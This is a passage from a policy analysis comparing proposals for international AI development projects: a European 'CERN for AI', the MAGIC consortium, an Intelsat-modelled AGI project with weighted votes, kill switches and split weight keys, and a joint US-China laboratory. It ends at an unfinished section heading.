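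The think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, puts the budget at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. About €25 billion would go into data centres. The think tank's *EU needs a CERN moment* equates the total to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The spending would recur because AI chips last only about four years. The think tank has since pressed for some of the same aims through RAISE, a more modest EU project. Its submission, *RAISE the bar*, argues that frontier research works best when computing power and talent are concentrated in one place.

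### One lawful developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much more drastic consortium. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below a limit; the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

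Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring inside a country, because cloud companies already track how much computing power their customers use. Member states would also set up a register of chips and ban exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. However, some cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, also train models, so they would have to report on themselves.

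The suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP was strict even in 2023, when GPT-4, then the leading model, had already used an estimated twenty times as much. At 40% utilisation, about 1,000 H100s, costing about $30 million, could reach the limit in a month, and a cluster of 100,000 would pass it in seven hours. Enforcing it would therefore mean monitoring many ordinary companies and universities as well as the frontier developers. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit over time, so even more organisations would need monitoring.

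Researchers at MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would slowly build stronger models only if they succeeded. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody has yet proved a frontier model safe in this sense, so the wait might be very long. People who fear superintelligence may accept a long wait, but governments would be joining partly for the promised benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medicines, and later ones might include a share of the profits from automating much of the economy.

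The facility would be cut off from the internet. Staff would work in compartmentalised teams, have their private lives monitored and face prison for leaks. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. They kept it from the public, but Soviet agents inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the bomb's design. A thief at MAGIC could do even more damage, because stolen weights would be ready to use, whereas the Soviets still had to build a bomb from the design.

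Hausenloy and colleagues want the site to be in a neutral country, and give Singapore as an example. Neither superpower would then have the hardware on its own soil. A European or American site could not give China that assurance. Singapore could not defend the site against either superpower, but seizing it would at least mean attacking a third country. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more varied research but be harder to secure.

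The paper gives no voting rule or budget. It suggests that many countries could join the ban on outside development while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. Those few would hold the world's only frontier models, so who they were and how they made decisions would matter more than anything else in the design. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), predicts that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of AI, but for a government outside the inner group, this would amount to trusting the members inside it.

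Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries might first ban large training runs at home, and that these bans could lead to a treaty. The forum post *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* quotes a summary of the MAGIC proposal and drew the objection that the key missing component is support from the major countries and companies. The United States would have to end the main line of research in its most valuable industry, and China would have to stop trying to catch up. Neither is likely to do so for an institution that has no written voting rules.

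### Without either superpower

Middle powers could start a consortium much sooner, since they would not need consent from Washington or Beijing. They also have considerable resources. If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China, then about 18% is in other countries, more than in China. However, American companies probably own much of that 18% and would obey American law in a crisis.

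One of the EU's existing "AI factories" can spend at most €400 million on compute, enough for some 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, according to the Centre for Future Generations. At that price, the €25 billion in the European plan would buy about 310,000. A GB200 is equivalent to roughly five H100s, so the total would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Used together, these units could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks.

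These figures are upper limits, because the €25 billion would also have to pay for buildings and power, and the chips would arrive over three years and serve many projects. American companies would keep buying chips in the meantime. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly ten times what the European laboratory would spend on data centres in an average year. Still, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a national stock of chips not much larger than the one estimated for the laboratory, so a shortage of chips would not by itself make a European laboratory irrelevant.

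People and organisation may be the harder problem. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public laboratory would remain two or three generations behind unless the leaders paused. In a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a co-author of an earlier proposal for a CERN for AI says they no longer favour a publicly funded attempt to compete directly with frontier laboratories. Petropoulos and colleagues answered this kind of pessimism with the example of DeepSeek, which had reached the frontier with relatively modest resources. But DeepSeek was a small private Chinese company that could change direction at will, whereas the European laboratory's research programmes would each run for five to seven years.

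A laboratory somewhat behind the frontier could still be useful as insurance. If an American company cut off its foreign customers, whether by choice or on government orders, a consortium's own model would keep hospitals and government offices running. Chinese open-weight models already offer some of this protection for free, so the consortium's model would have to be better, or at least easier to trust. A government might reasonably pay for a model whose training data it could inspect. The co-author who gave up on competing at the frontier also distrusts strategies that rely on open models and thinks Europe should focus on building more compute.

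Insurance would give the members little say in what American and Chinese developers do. To gain more influence, they would need something to withhold, and the chip supply chain is their best candidate. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. If these suppliers acted together, they could keep the growth of either superpower's compute well below its present rate.

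The threat would work slowly, because existing chips would keep running for years. It would also be dangerous to make, because ASML's machines contain American parts and South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on American military support. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's sales to China, largely at Washington's request, so the United States has more influence over the supply of chips and chipmaking machines than the countries that produce them. A coalition could more credibly ask for something modest, such as guaranteed access to American models or a place on inspection teams, than demand that the United States stop training. Even a modest request would require the members to act together, though some of them compete for the same chip orders.

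### A missing plan, or the wrong institution

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, thinks the main obstacle to a global CERN for AI is that nobody has worked out the details. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says supporters have not shown how the project would fit the interests of companies and governments. They also have not settled which countries would join, whether the project would absorb existing laboratories or start afresh, who would make its decisions and who would profit from its results. He considers scepticism natural until they answer these questions.

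Brundage's own sketch begins with a small coalition of companies and countries. The members would first develop secure chips and data centres, so that nobody could remove a model's weights without a highly visible decision involving many people. They would then work on safety and agree on a plan for building systems far beyond human intelligence. After that, they would pool their most advanced methods, build such systems, and finally distribute smaller versions around the world. Brundage argues that if they pooled their methods first, spies would soon steal the results.

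This order would let competitors take the early steps together without trusting each other much. Better chip security would be worth having even if the coalition later fell apart. China's role is less clear. Brundage suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences. He recognises that this could make the project look controlled by the American security services, and Beijing would surely see it that way.

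In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert praises the practical detail of the European blueprint, which answers many of his questions. But Petropoulos and colleagues avoid the hardest ones, such as why OpenAI or the Chinese government would join, because their plan does not need either.

Other critics think more detail would not help. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that catastrophe could come within months or years, and that the bottleneck in AI safety is political will and enforcement rather than research. In its view, the most helpful version of CERN, a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies, is unrealistic because their chief executives would never agree to it. The realistic version, another laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety. The paper proposes that governments instead agree on red lines, meaning things no developer may do, and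 then create an agency to inspect for violations.

The post supports this order with the history of nuclear arms control, among other cases, but the nuclear example fits badly. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency eleven years before they opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and the agency's inspectors already had years of experience when the treaty greatly expanded their work.

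*IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a design published by the Future of Life Institute, combines inspection with a joint laboratory. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules on the safe use of compute could import large numbers of chips. Frontier training would take place in one international facility, and the inspection agency would supervise the release of its models. Countries would have a reason to accept inspectors because they would get access to frontier models in return. The design would need the agreement of the same two governments and the same companies as MAGIC.

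A smaller laboratory could help without that agreement by developing the methods inspectors will need to check what a chip has been doing without seeing the owner's secrets. The European plan already includes research on tamper-resistant hardware for this purpose. Such research could follow CERN's original rules fairly closely, with open publication and equal votes, because a reliable inspection method is more useful to each side if the other side has it too. It would cost far less than €30 billion, since it does not require training a frontier model.

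## A multinational project with weighted votes, modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, wants to adapt Intelsat's model for a project to build AGI. Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, weighted its members' votes. The United States started with 61% of them and later agreed to a limit of 40%. CERN, by contrast, gives every member state one vote, a rule the United States would be unlikely to accept in a project built around its own chips and companies.

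### Why the United States shared its satellites

By the spring of 1961 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first human into orbit. But the United States was ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory. In May he announced plans for a worldwide satellite network along with the moon landing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. It had the technology, and Comsat, the private company that Congress set up in 1962 to build the network, raised $200 million from investors.

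Washington wanted partners mainly because it was competing for the goodwill of developing countries, and a purely American system would have won less of it. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own network, mostly for rich countries. Washington also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their soil. In later testimony for a US telecommunications agency, Gleason described Intelsat as partly a counterweight to Soviet dominance in space technology. The United States was therefore sharing control with its allies to compete with its rival, which is much easier than sharing control with the rival.

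### The first bargain and the second

Intelsat began with eleven countries, according to COMSAT (1978). The original rules, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs: 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone.

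Fourteen kinds of decision, including satellite design, the budget and large contracts, needed votes in favour that exceeded those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points from its allies. Britain and France together had enough, but France and West Germany, with 12.2, did not. The members other than the United States had only 39 points in total, so nothing could pass against American wishes.

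If the members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. The agreement also limited new members to 17% of the votes. If new members took the full 17%, the American share would fall to 50.6% (83% of 61%).

Comsat was the American member and also managed the whole system. It took its voting instructions from three US government agencies, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), an audit for the Senate. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. They also worked quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, and its network covered the world in time for 500 million people to watch the moon landing in 1969.

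The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The interim agreement required a conference on definitive arrangements that would give every member a chance to help determine general policy. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect four years later. The United Nations published it as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

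Under the new rules, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board members, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, 17 members could therefore override the United States and two of its allies. Comsat lost its permanent role as manager and stayed on as a contractor for six years.

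According to Forethought's history, Washington agreed to this because it expected its technological lead to shrink anyway and cared most about early choices, above all the type of satellite. The stakes were also modest, since Intelsat mainly carried telephone calls and television, and armed forces had their own satellites. The United States still controlled the rockets, so its influence fell less than its share of the votes.

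Intelsat later lost market share to fibre-optic cables and to rival satellite companies, which the United States began to permit in 1984. GAO reported that members complained they could not respond quickly to the market because so many governments had to agree. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### The terms of "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines a proposal with a plain-English draft treaty. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

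Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could join by buying equity, and companies could buy it too but would get no votes. MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. To make membership easier for China to accept, he would also deny founder status to Taiwan, which could join as "Chinese Taipei".

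Members would need permission for any training run outside the project above 10^27 FLOP. They would also have to let overseers check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than the MAGIC proposal's, so many fewer organisations would need monitoring. The project could change the limit as training methods improve.

A country that did not join could still be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept below the limit and did not attack members, for instance by hacking them. It could then buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut all other non-members out of AI-related trade. The draft treaty lists the right to buy advanced chips as a benefit of membership, so a country in good standing might still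 have to join to buy them.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. It would own the results and might pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a large lead would be worth it because the project would have time to pause at dangerous moments.

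Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, dividing half of it equally and half in proportion to population. Countries and companies outside the founding group could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, with a simple majority required for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for major ones.

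Major decisions include choosing the company that develops the models, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty. They also include setting limits on the "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave. MacAskill wants these limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

How much power two-thirds of the votes would leave to the allies depends on who votes:

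| Who votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 52/100 = 52% | No, it needs another 14.7 points |
| Founders and countries in good standing, because companies own the 23% or nobody has bought it yet | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

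The United States has a majority in every case, so it could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision. Even when all shares are voted, the allies would find it hard to block a major decision that the United States supported, because they would need more than two-thirds of the 48 points that the United States does not hold.

At first, the United States could probably pass major decisions alone, because nobody would yet have bought any of the 23%. Other countries could end this by buying just over one percentage point, since the United States' 52 points would be exactly two-thirds of the 78 held once one point was sold. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, and countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10%, each point would cost about $11 billion, which several governments could afford.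 But excluding a country that wants to join is also a major decision, so the United States could turn these buyers away and sell the shares to companies.

The draft treaty does not make clear whether countries in good standing would have votes. It gives them equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If they had no votes, the allies would be worse off, because outside countries would have to buy more than 11 points to bring the American share below two-thirds.

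MacAskill's summary of the proposal guards against all this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, so the United States would always have to persuade five allies. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission looks accidental, since MacAskill says he wants meaningful constraints on American power in the most important decisions. But the treaty as drafted would let the United States amend it alone whenever it held two-thirds of the votes.

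Intelsat's first agreement avoided the problem by setting the voting threshold at the largest member's share of the vote plus 12.5 points. Under this rule, the largest member always needs support from another member, whoever buys the shares.

The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, choosing its size and stopping it. A safety policy, which the members would adopt by a two-thirds vote, could restrict training, but otherwise the United States could decide these questions alone.

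### Kill switches

MacAskill adds physical checks because votes would mean little if the United States took over the data centres after the project had built AGI. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

The proposal leaves open whether one government could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could stop a project that other countries' hospitals and armies might depend on, and a hacker would need to break into only one of nine governments. If several governments had to agree, the host might finish copying the weights before they reached agreement.

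A host could also disconnect the switch, since the signal has to pass through equipment on its territory. An expiring permit would be harder to defeat, because the chips would stop unless they received a new code from the founders every few days, and cutting the connection would therefore shut them down. American companies design most of these chips, so the other founders would need to inspect them closely for a hidden way around the permit.

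MacAskill (2026) concedes in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the proposal with footnotes, that the United States might not accept kill switches. A colleague suggested instead giving each founder a share of the chips and the ability to destroy that share if others broke the agreement. If the United States were the one to break the agreement, it could keep its own chips running but would lose everyone else's. Even so, it could requisition commercial data centres at home, where most of the world's AI compute is, so the model weights need protection as well as the project's chips.

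### Splitting the weights

The founders would encrypt the model's weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into parts so that a set number of them are needed to recover it. The simplest way to use it would be to encrypt the weights with one key and split that key among the founders.

Suppose three countries share a key, and any two of them must be able to recover it. The key is 7. A trusted device picks a random number, in this case 4, and calculates each country's part:

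part = key + random number × country's number

Country 1 receives 7 + 4 = 11, country 2 receives 15 and country 3 receives 19. The device then erases the key and the random number. If countries 1 and 3 cooperate, they see that their parts differ by 8 over two steps, so the random number was 4 and the key is 11 − 4 = 7. Country 1 alone knows only that two unknown numbers add up to 11. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so one part gives no information about the key.

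The same method can let any six of nine founding countries recover the key, using a longer formula with five random numbers. Five dishonest founders could not recover it, and if three founders lost their parts, the other six still could. But six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. The United States might insist that its part always be one of the six.

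This arrangement protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. A chip can't normally calculate with encrypted numbers, so the founders must unlock the weights before anyone can run the model. A popular model runs day and night on thousands of chips, and each group of chips that serves users needs a working copy. The host government controls the building and could try to read the weights from the chips' memory. Some chips make theft harder by encrypting their memory and decrypting it only inside the processor, but few attackers would be more capable than a government with unlimited physical access. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are far too slow for frontier models.

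The model is also vulnerable to seizure during training. The weights change throughout a run, and the data centre holds a usable copy until someone encrypts the finished model. A government that wanted to seize the model could wait until the last day of training, when the founders would still have nothing to split.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a check that would apply earlier. The chips would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so each would have a veto. This could prevent an unauthorised run on seized chips, but it would not protect a model that the parties had already agreed to train. Chip designers would also have to build the necessary security features into future hardware.

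### Restrained American leadership

These checks would make an American takeover harder, but the United States would still lead the project, with some restraints, rather than share control of it. Washington could decide ordinary questions alone and would host half the data centres. MacAskill acknowledges that his proposal would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controlled. He thinks Washington would not accept less influence. If the alternative is a purely American project, even weak checks are valuable to the allies. The founders' veto on releasing or deploying models would be a substantial check if the treaty included it.

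The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. They have more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964, when Europe considered building a rival satellite system but realised it lacked the technology. MacAskill wants the allies to form a bloc before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did.

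The allies' leverage would shrink as the project succeeded, because the United States would need new chips less once it had AGI. The promise of a later renegotiation is therefore less reassuring than it was for Intelsat, where the Europeans expected to become stronger with time. Five years after AGI, the United States might be far stronger relative to its allies, and the draft treaty does not say what the definitive arrangements must contain. The allies should therefore settle the final voting rules before they contribute their money and chips.

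Belfield proposes a partnership in which the allies would have even less formal power. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the costs and get different levels of access, with Lockheed Martin as the lead contractor. The US government would make decisions after informing or consulting its allies and the companies, and allies could object or leave. All the main computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services.

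Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. He argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since Washington would struggle to persuade several allies and companies to join one in secret. A rival would be less reassured if Washington could act without its partners' consent.

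Leaving would also harm the allies more than it would harm the United States, which would keep the clusters and the weights. Belfield himself recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the wartime atomic bomb project and that the United States denied them access to the bomb afterwards. MacAskill's split keys and foreign data centres would protect allies from being shut out better than a right to leave would.

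With more partners, the technology could leak from more places. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that any multinational project could prevent this and thought it might be reason enough to reject the idea. MacAskill also lists security as a drawback. He has become more hesitant about a multinational project overall, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend.

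### What China would gain by joining

The Soviet Union received a similar invitation in 1964 and refused it. It would have had 0.5% of Intelsat's votes against 61% for the United States, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), an intelligence memorandum on the rival organisation that Moscow founded. Intersputnik gave every member one vote, but only the Soviet Union had the satellites and the rockets to launch them, so the CIA expected Moscow to decide policy anyway. In 1972 Intersputnik had nine members and Intelsat had 83.

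China could hold more than 0.5%. As a country in good standing, it would receive just under 1% of the equity without paying, because of its large population. If it then bought the entire 23%, it would hold about 24%, which is more than all the American allies combined but less than the third it would need to block a major decision. A much smaller purchase would stop the United States from passing such decisions alone, so the allies would have their own reason to want China to join.

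China would benefit most from the right to buy advanced chips, which American export controls now deny it. Washington would worry that China could use those chips in a covert project. China's existing stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents could already complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks if it worked as one cluster. The members would need a way to check that China was not using its chips this way, but the draft treaty requires verification without explaining how it would work.

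In return, China would have to give up frontier training outside the project, although its developers are only months behind the American ones. It would have no kill switch, no part of the key and none of the project's data centres, because MacAskill reserves these for founders. If the United States broke its promise to respect Chinese sovereignty, China could do little about it through the project. A larger shareholding would not change this, but founder status would at least give China some of the physical checks.

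Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group addresses an obstacle to China's joining. The government in Taipei belonged to Intelsat until December 1976, and Beijing joined eight months later. But the project would deny a founder's powers to Taiwan, the home of its main chip manufacturer, to attract China, which might still refuse.

China might accept these terms if it expected to lose the race. Otherwise, it would probably prefer to deal with the project from outside, as the Soviet Union eventually did with Intelsat. According to *Soviet Space Cooperation*, Moscow used Intelsat's satellites without owning a share, sent observers to its meetings and showed interest in full membership in 1985. The Soviet Union could do this while keeping its own satellites, but China would have to stop its frontier training even to remain in good standing with the project.

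## A laboratory run jointly by the United States and China

MacAskill's plan would let China into an American-led project as a minority shareholder. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes making China an equal partner. The two governments would merge a leading AI company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called OpenSeek and fund it until it is the best AI laboratory in the world.

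In *A Joint International AI Lab*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". They look for ways to stop sensitive information from leaking, whereas Goldstein and Salib would welcome leaks between the two sides of OpenSeek.

### Why a laboratory and not a ban

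Goldstein and Salib fear an AI race for much the same reasons as Rendall and colleagues, but they reject disarmament as a remedy. The United States and Russia could each spend the savings from cutting their nuclear arsenals on something more useful, but a country that gave up frontier AI would also give up the medicines, inventions and wealth it might bring.

Copying a model costs almost nothing, however, so whichever country is ahead could let the other catch up at once by handing over the weights. But if both governments promised to share, each would suspect the other of handing over an inferior model and keeping a better one secret. A joint laboratory is meant to remove that suspicion. As long as it makes the world's best models, a government with access to them knows that it has not fallen behind.

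The laboratory would therefore have to stay ahead of everyone, including any secret project run by its own members. If the two countries contributed equally and China put in its whole stock of about two million H100-equivalents, OpenSeek would have four million and the United States would have about ten million left. The United States could secretly match the laboratory with two-fifths of those. It might need fewer, because a covert project could start from OpenSeek's weights and methods and add its own discoveries. Having the best researchers would help OpenSeek, but it could be sure of its lead only if the United States contributed far more chips than China or limited what American companies did with the rest.

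### What it would build, and where

OpenSeek would train frontier models. Cass-Beggs and colleagues model its operating procedures and decision-making on those of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest germs. Staff work behind airlocks, wearing sealed suits or using sealed cabinets, and filters clean the air before it leaves. The comparison suits AI fairly well, since a thief needs only a tiny sample of a virus, which can be grown into more, or one copy of a model's weights. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want OpenSeek to have plans for responding to global security threats that AI development might create.

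Another CIGI paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggests which work would belong in such a laboratory. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only inside the joint laboratory. Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

A laboratory that studied only safety would be easier to agree on, but safety research can also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which researchers do to make models behave better but which also makes them more useful. A safety laboratory would also need frontier models to study, and the companies or governments that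 have them might refuse to provide them.

Goldstein and Salib do not say where OpenSeek's hardware would be. If it were all in the United States, the US government could cut off China's access. A site in a neutral country would reassure both sides more. The partners could also put half the chips in each country, but training one model across distant sites is slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which training this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, though with a very small model. He adds that scattered sites are harder to secure and monitor.

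Putting chips in China would mean lifting American export controls, at least for the laboratory. Washington could not get the chips back if the project failed. They would wear out or become obsolete within several years, but that is a long time when the two countries' models are only months apart.

The laboratory's site matters because a partner with few staff there has little idea what the host is doing. France, for example, helped China build its first Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, in Wuhan, and hoped for joint research, but French scientists had little part in the work once the laboratory opened.

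### Who keeps the model

OpenSeek would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. If each government held the weights of its own version, neither could cut off the other's access. However, either could retrain its copy for cyberattacks without the other being able to stop it, and thieves would have two sets of weights to target. Splitting the key to the weights, as MacAskill proposes, would prevent unilateral use but let either government block both from using the model.

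A copy is of limited use without chips to run it, so Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. If this covered all AI compute, each country would have about 41% of the world's total. The United States would have to give China about 5.3 million H100-equivalents, worth about $160 billion at $30,000 each, or let China buy chips freely until it caught up. Goldstein and Salib might accept a less equal split, since the gap they call unacceptable is 10,000 to one and the present gap is about seven to one.

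OpenSeek would merge only one company from each country, so it would have to outspend Google, Anthropic and other competitors year after year. MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would avoid this problem by banning advanced development everywhere else. Bringing the other companies in would also remove the competition, but Belfield estimates that buying out the leading American companies would cost trillions of dollars. He expects strong legal and political opposition if the government tried to take them for less than the market price.

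OpenSeek also has no terms for a breakup. By default, each side would keep the chips on its soil, any copies of the model it already held, and whatever its researchers remembered. If all the training hardware were in the United States, China would leave with an excellent model but little hardware to train the next one. If the hardware were divided equally, the two countries would resume competing from nearly equal positions, and the United States would have lost its current advantage. The partners would have to agree on terms before the first chips arrived, because afterwards one of them would have less reason to negotiate.

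### The space station and the fusion reactor

Rivals have shared expensive projects before. Cooperation on the International Space Station continued after Russia annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine, largely because neither Russia nor the United States could easily run the station alone. Russian engines and cargo ships provided most of the thrust that kept it in orbit, while the United States supplied the gyroscopes that held it steady and most of its electricity. From 2011 to 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft.

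Mutual dependence kept the United States and Russia working together on the International Space Station, but it also gave each a reason to find substitutes for what the other provided. NASA suspended most contact with Russia in 2014 but exempted the station. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of the Russian space agency warned that the station might fall out of orbit without Russian help. The two agencies still agreed that summer to carry each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028. Meanwhile, NASA tested whether an American cargo ship could raise the station's orbit.

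China has no comparable leverage over an AI laboratory. It could offer engineers, electricity and rare earths, the metals that much electronic equipment needs, but the United States already trains frontier models without a Chinese partner. The most important equipment, the chips, comes from the United States and its allies. The partners would have to deliberately make the United States dependent on China, for instance by splitting the key to the model's weights between them.

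The station also let each side keep its secrets. Russian rockets carried American astronauts without NASA learning how to build the engines, and the two sides' modules only had to fit together where they joined. But a model's weights do not divide as neatly into American and Chinese parts.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is closer to OpenSeek in its membership, since both the United States and China belong to it. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost and six other members pay about 9% each, mostly by building components. All members have access to the technology the project produces. Russia delivered a large magnet coil to the site even after it invaded Ukraine.

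This arrangement gives every country experience in building reactor parts, but has also made construction slow and complicated. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on course to overtake it. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of OpenSeek, which is to stay ahead. ITER's members can tolerate delay because a rival that finished first would not gain a decisive weapon.

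### "Neither feasible nor desirable"

Belfield opposes a joint project between the United States and China. He argues that CERN, ITER and the space station could include adversaries because they were mainly scientific and had little military use, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset. He also considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptably high. He would keep China out of an American-led project but reassure it, for example by sharing edited safety assessments and perhaps allowing inspections.

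Goldstein and Salib respond to concerns about espionage by comparing OpenSeek to Silicon Valley house parties, where engineers from competing companies swap ideas. The companies count these leaks as a loss, but they argue that two countries that wanted to advance together would both gain from them. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing gives their argument some support. Bucknall and colleagues credit the laboratory with the 2015 invention of residual networks, a technique that nearly all large models still use, and its first head later founded a Chinese AI company.

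This answer covers only what the partners intend to share. American staff would also know things about their former employers, the security of American chips or the weaknesses of American networks. A spy could pass this knowledge on, or plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in software that both countries used.

Protecting the laboratory from third parties would also be awkward. Belfield describes government facilities that require staff to be citizens and to have no close family in a hostile state, where someone could threaten them. In a joint laboratory, each government would have to exempt about half the staff from such rules. One country's security service could guard the site more tightly on its own, but the other country would be unlikely to trust it.

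China would gain more at first. Its developers would catch up by seven months or more on the day OpenSeek opened, and they would probably get better chips. The United States would gain Chinese researchers and an assurance that China had not secretly overtaken it, though the proposal does not forbid either country from running its own projects. Goldstein and Salib say peace would only require "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Belfield thinks a clear lead for the United States and its allies would make AI development safer, because a project with no close competitor can take its time. If he is right, the United States would give up something valuable by joining OpenSeek, even if no spy ever entered the laboratory. But the lead he has in mind is larger than the current American lead in models, and American companies are not taking their time now.

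Both governments would also have to raise money for the laboratory. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. The American figure is about twelve times NASA's annual budget. Goldstein and Salib say both governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory, but most of the American money belongs to companies that expect to profit from it.

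Congress has been unreliable in funding joint projects that cost far less. It pulled the United States out of ITER in the late 1990s, and after the country rejoined, it cut the 2008 contribution from a planned $160 million to about $11 million. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China, which had no part in the International Space Station, built its own station. China's legislature would be less of an obstacle because it approves what the Communist Party leadership decides, but the leadership would still have to want a project that Chinese companies could not control.

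Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier AI may eventually need state money anyway. Belfield estimates that a single training cluster will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which supports their point. But a government paying that much would probably prefer a national project or one with its allies.

### Safety research that rivals can share

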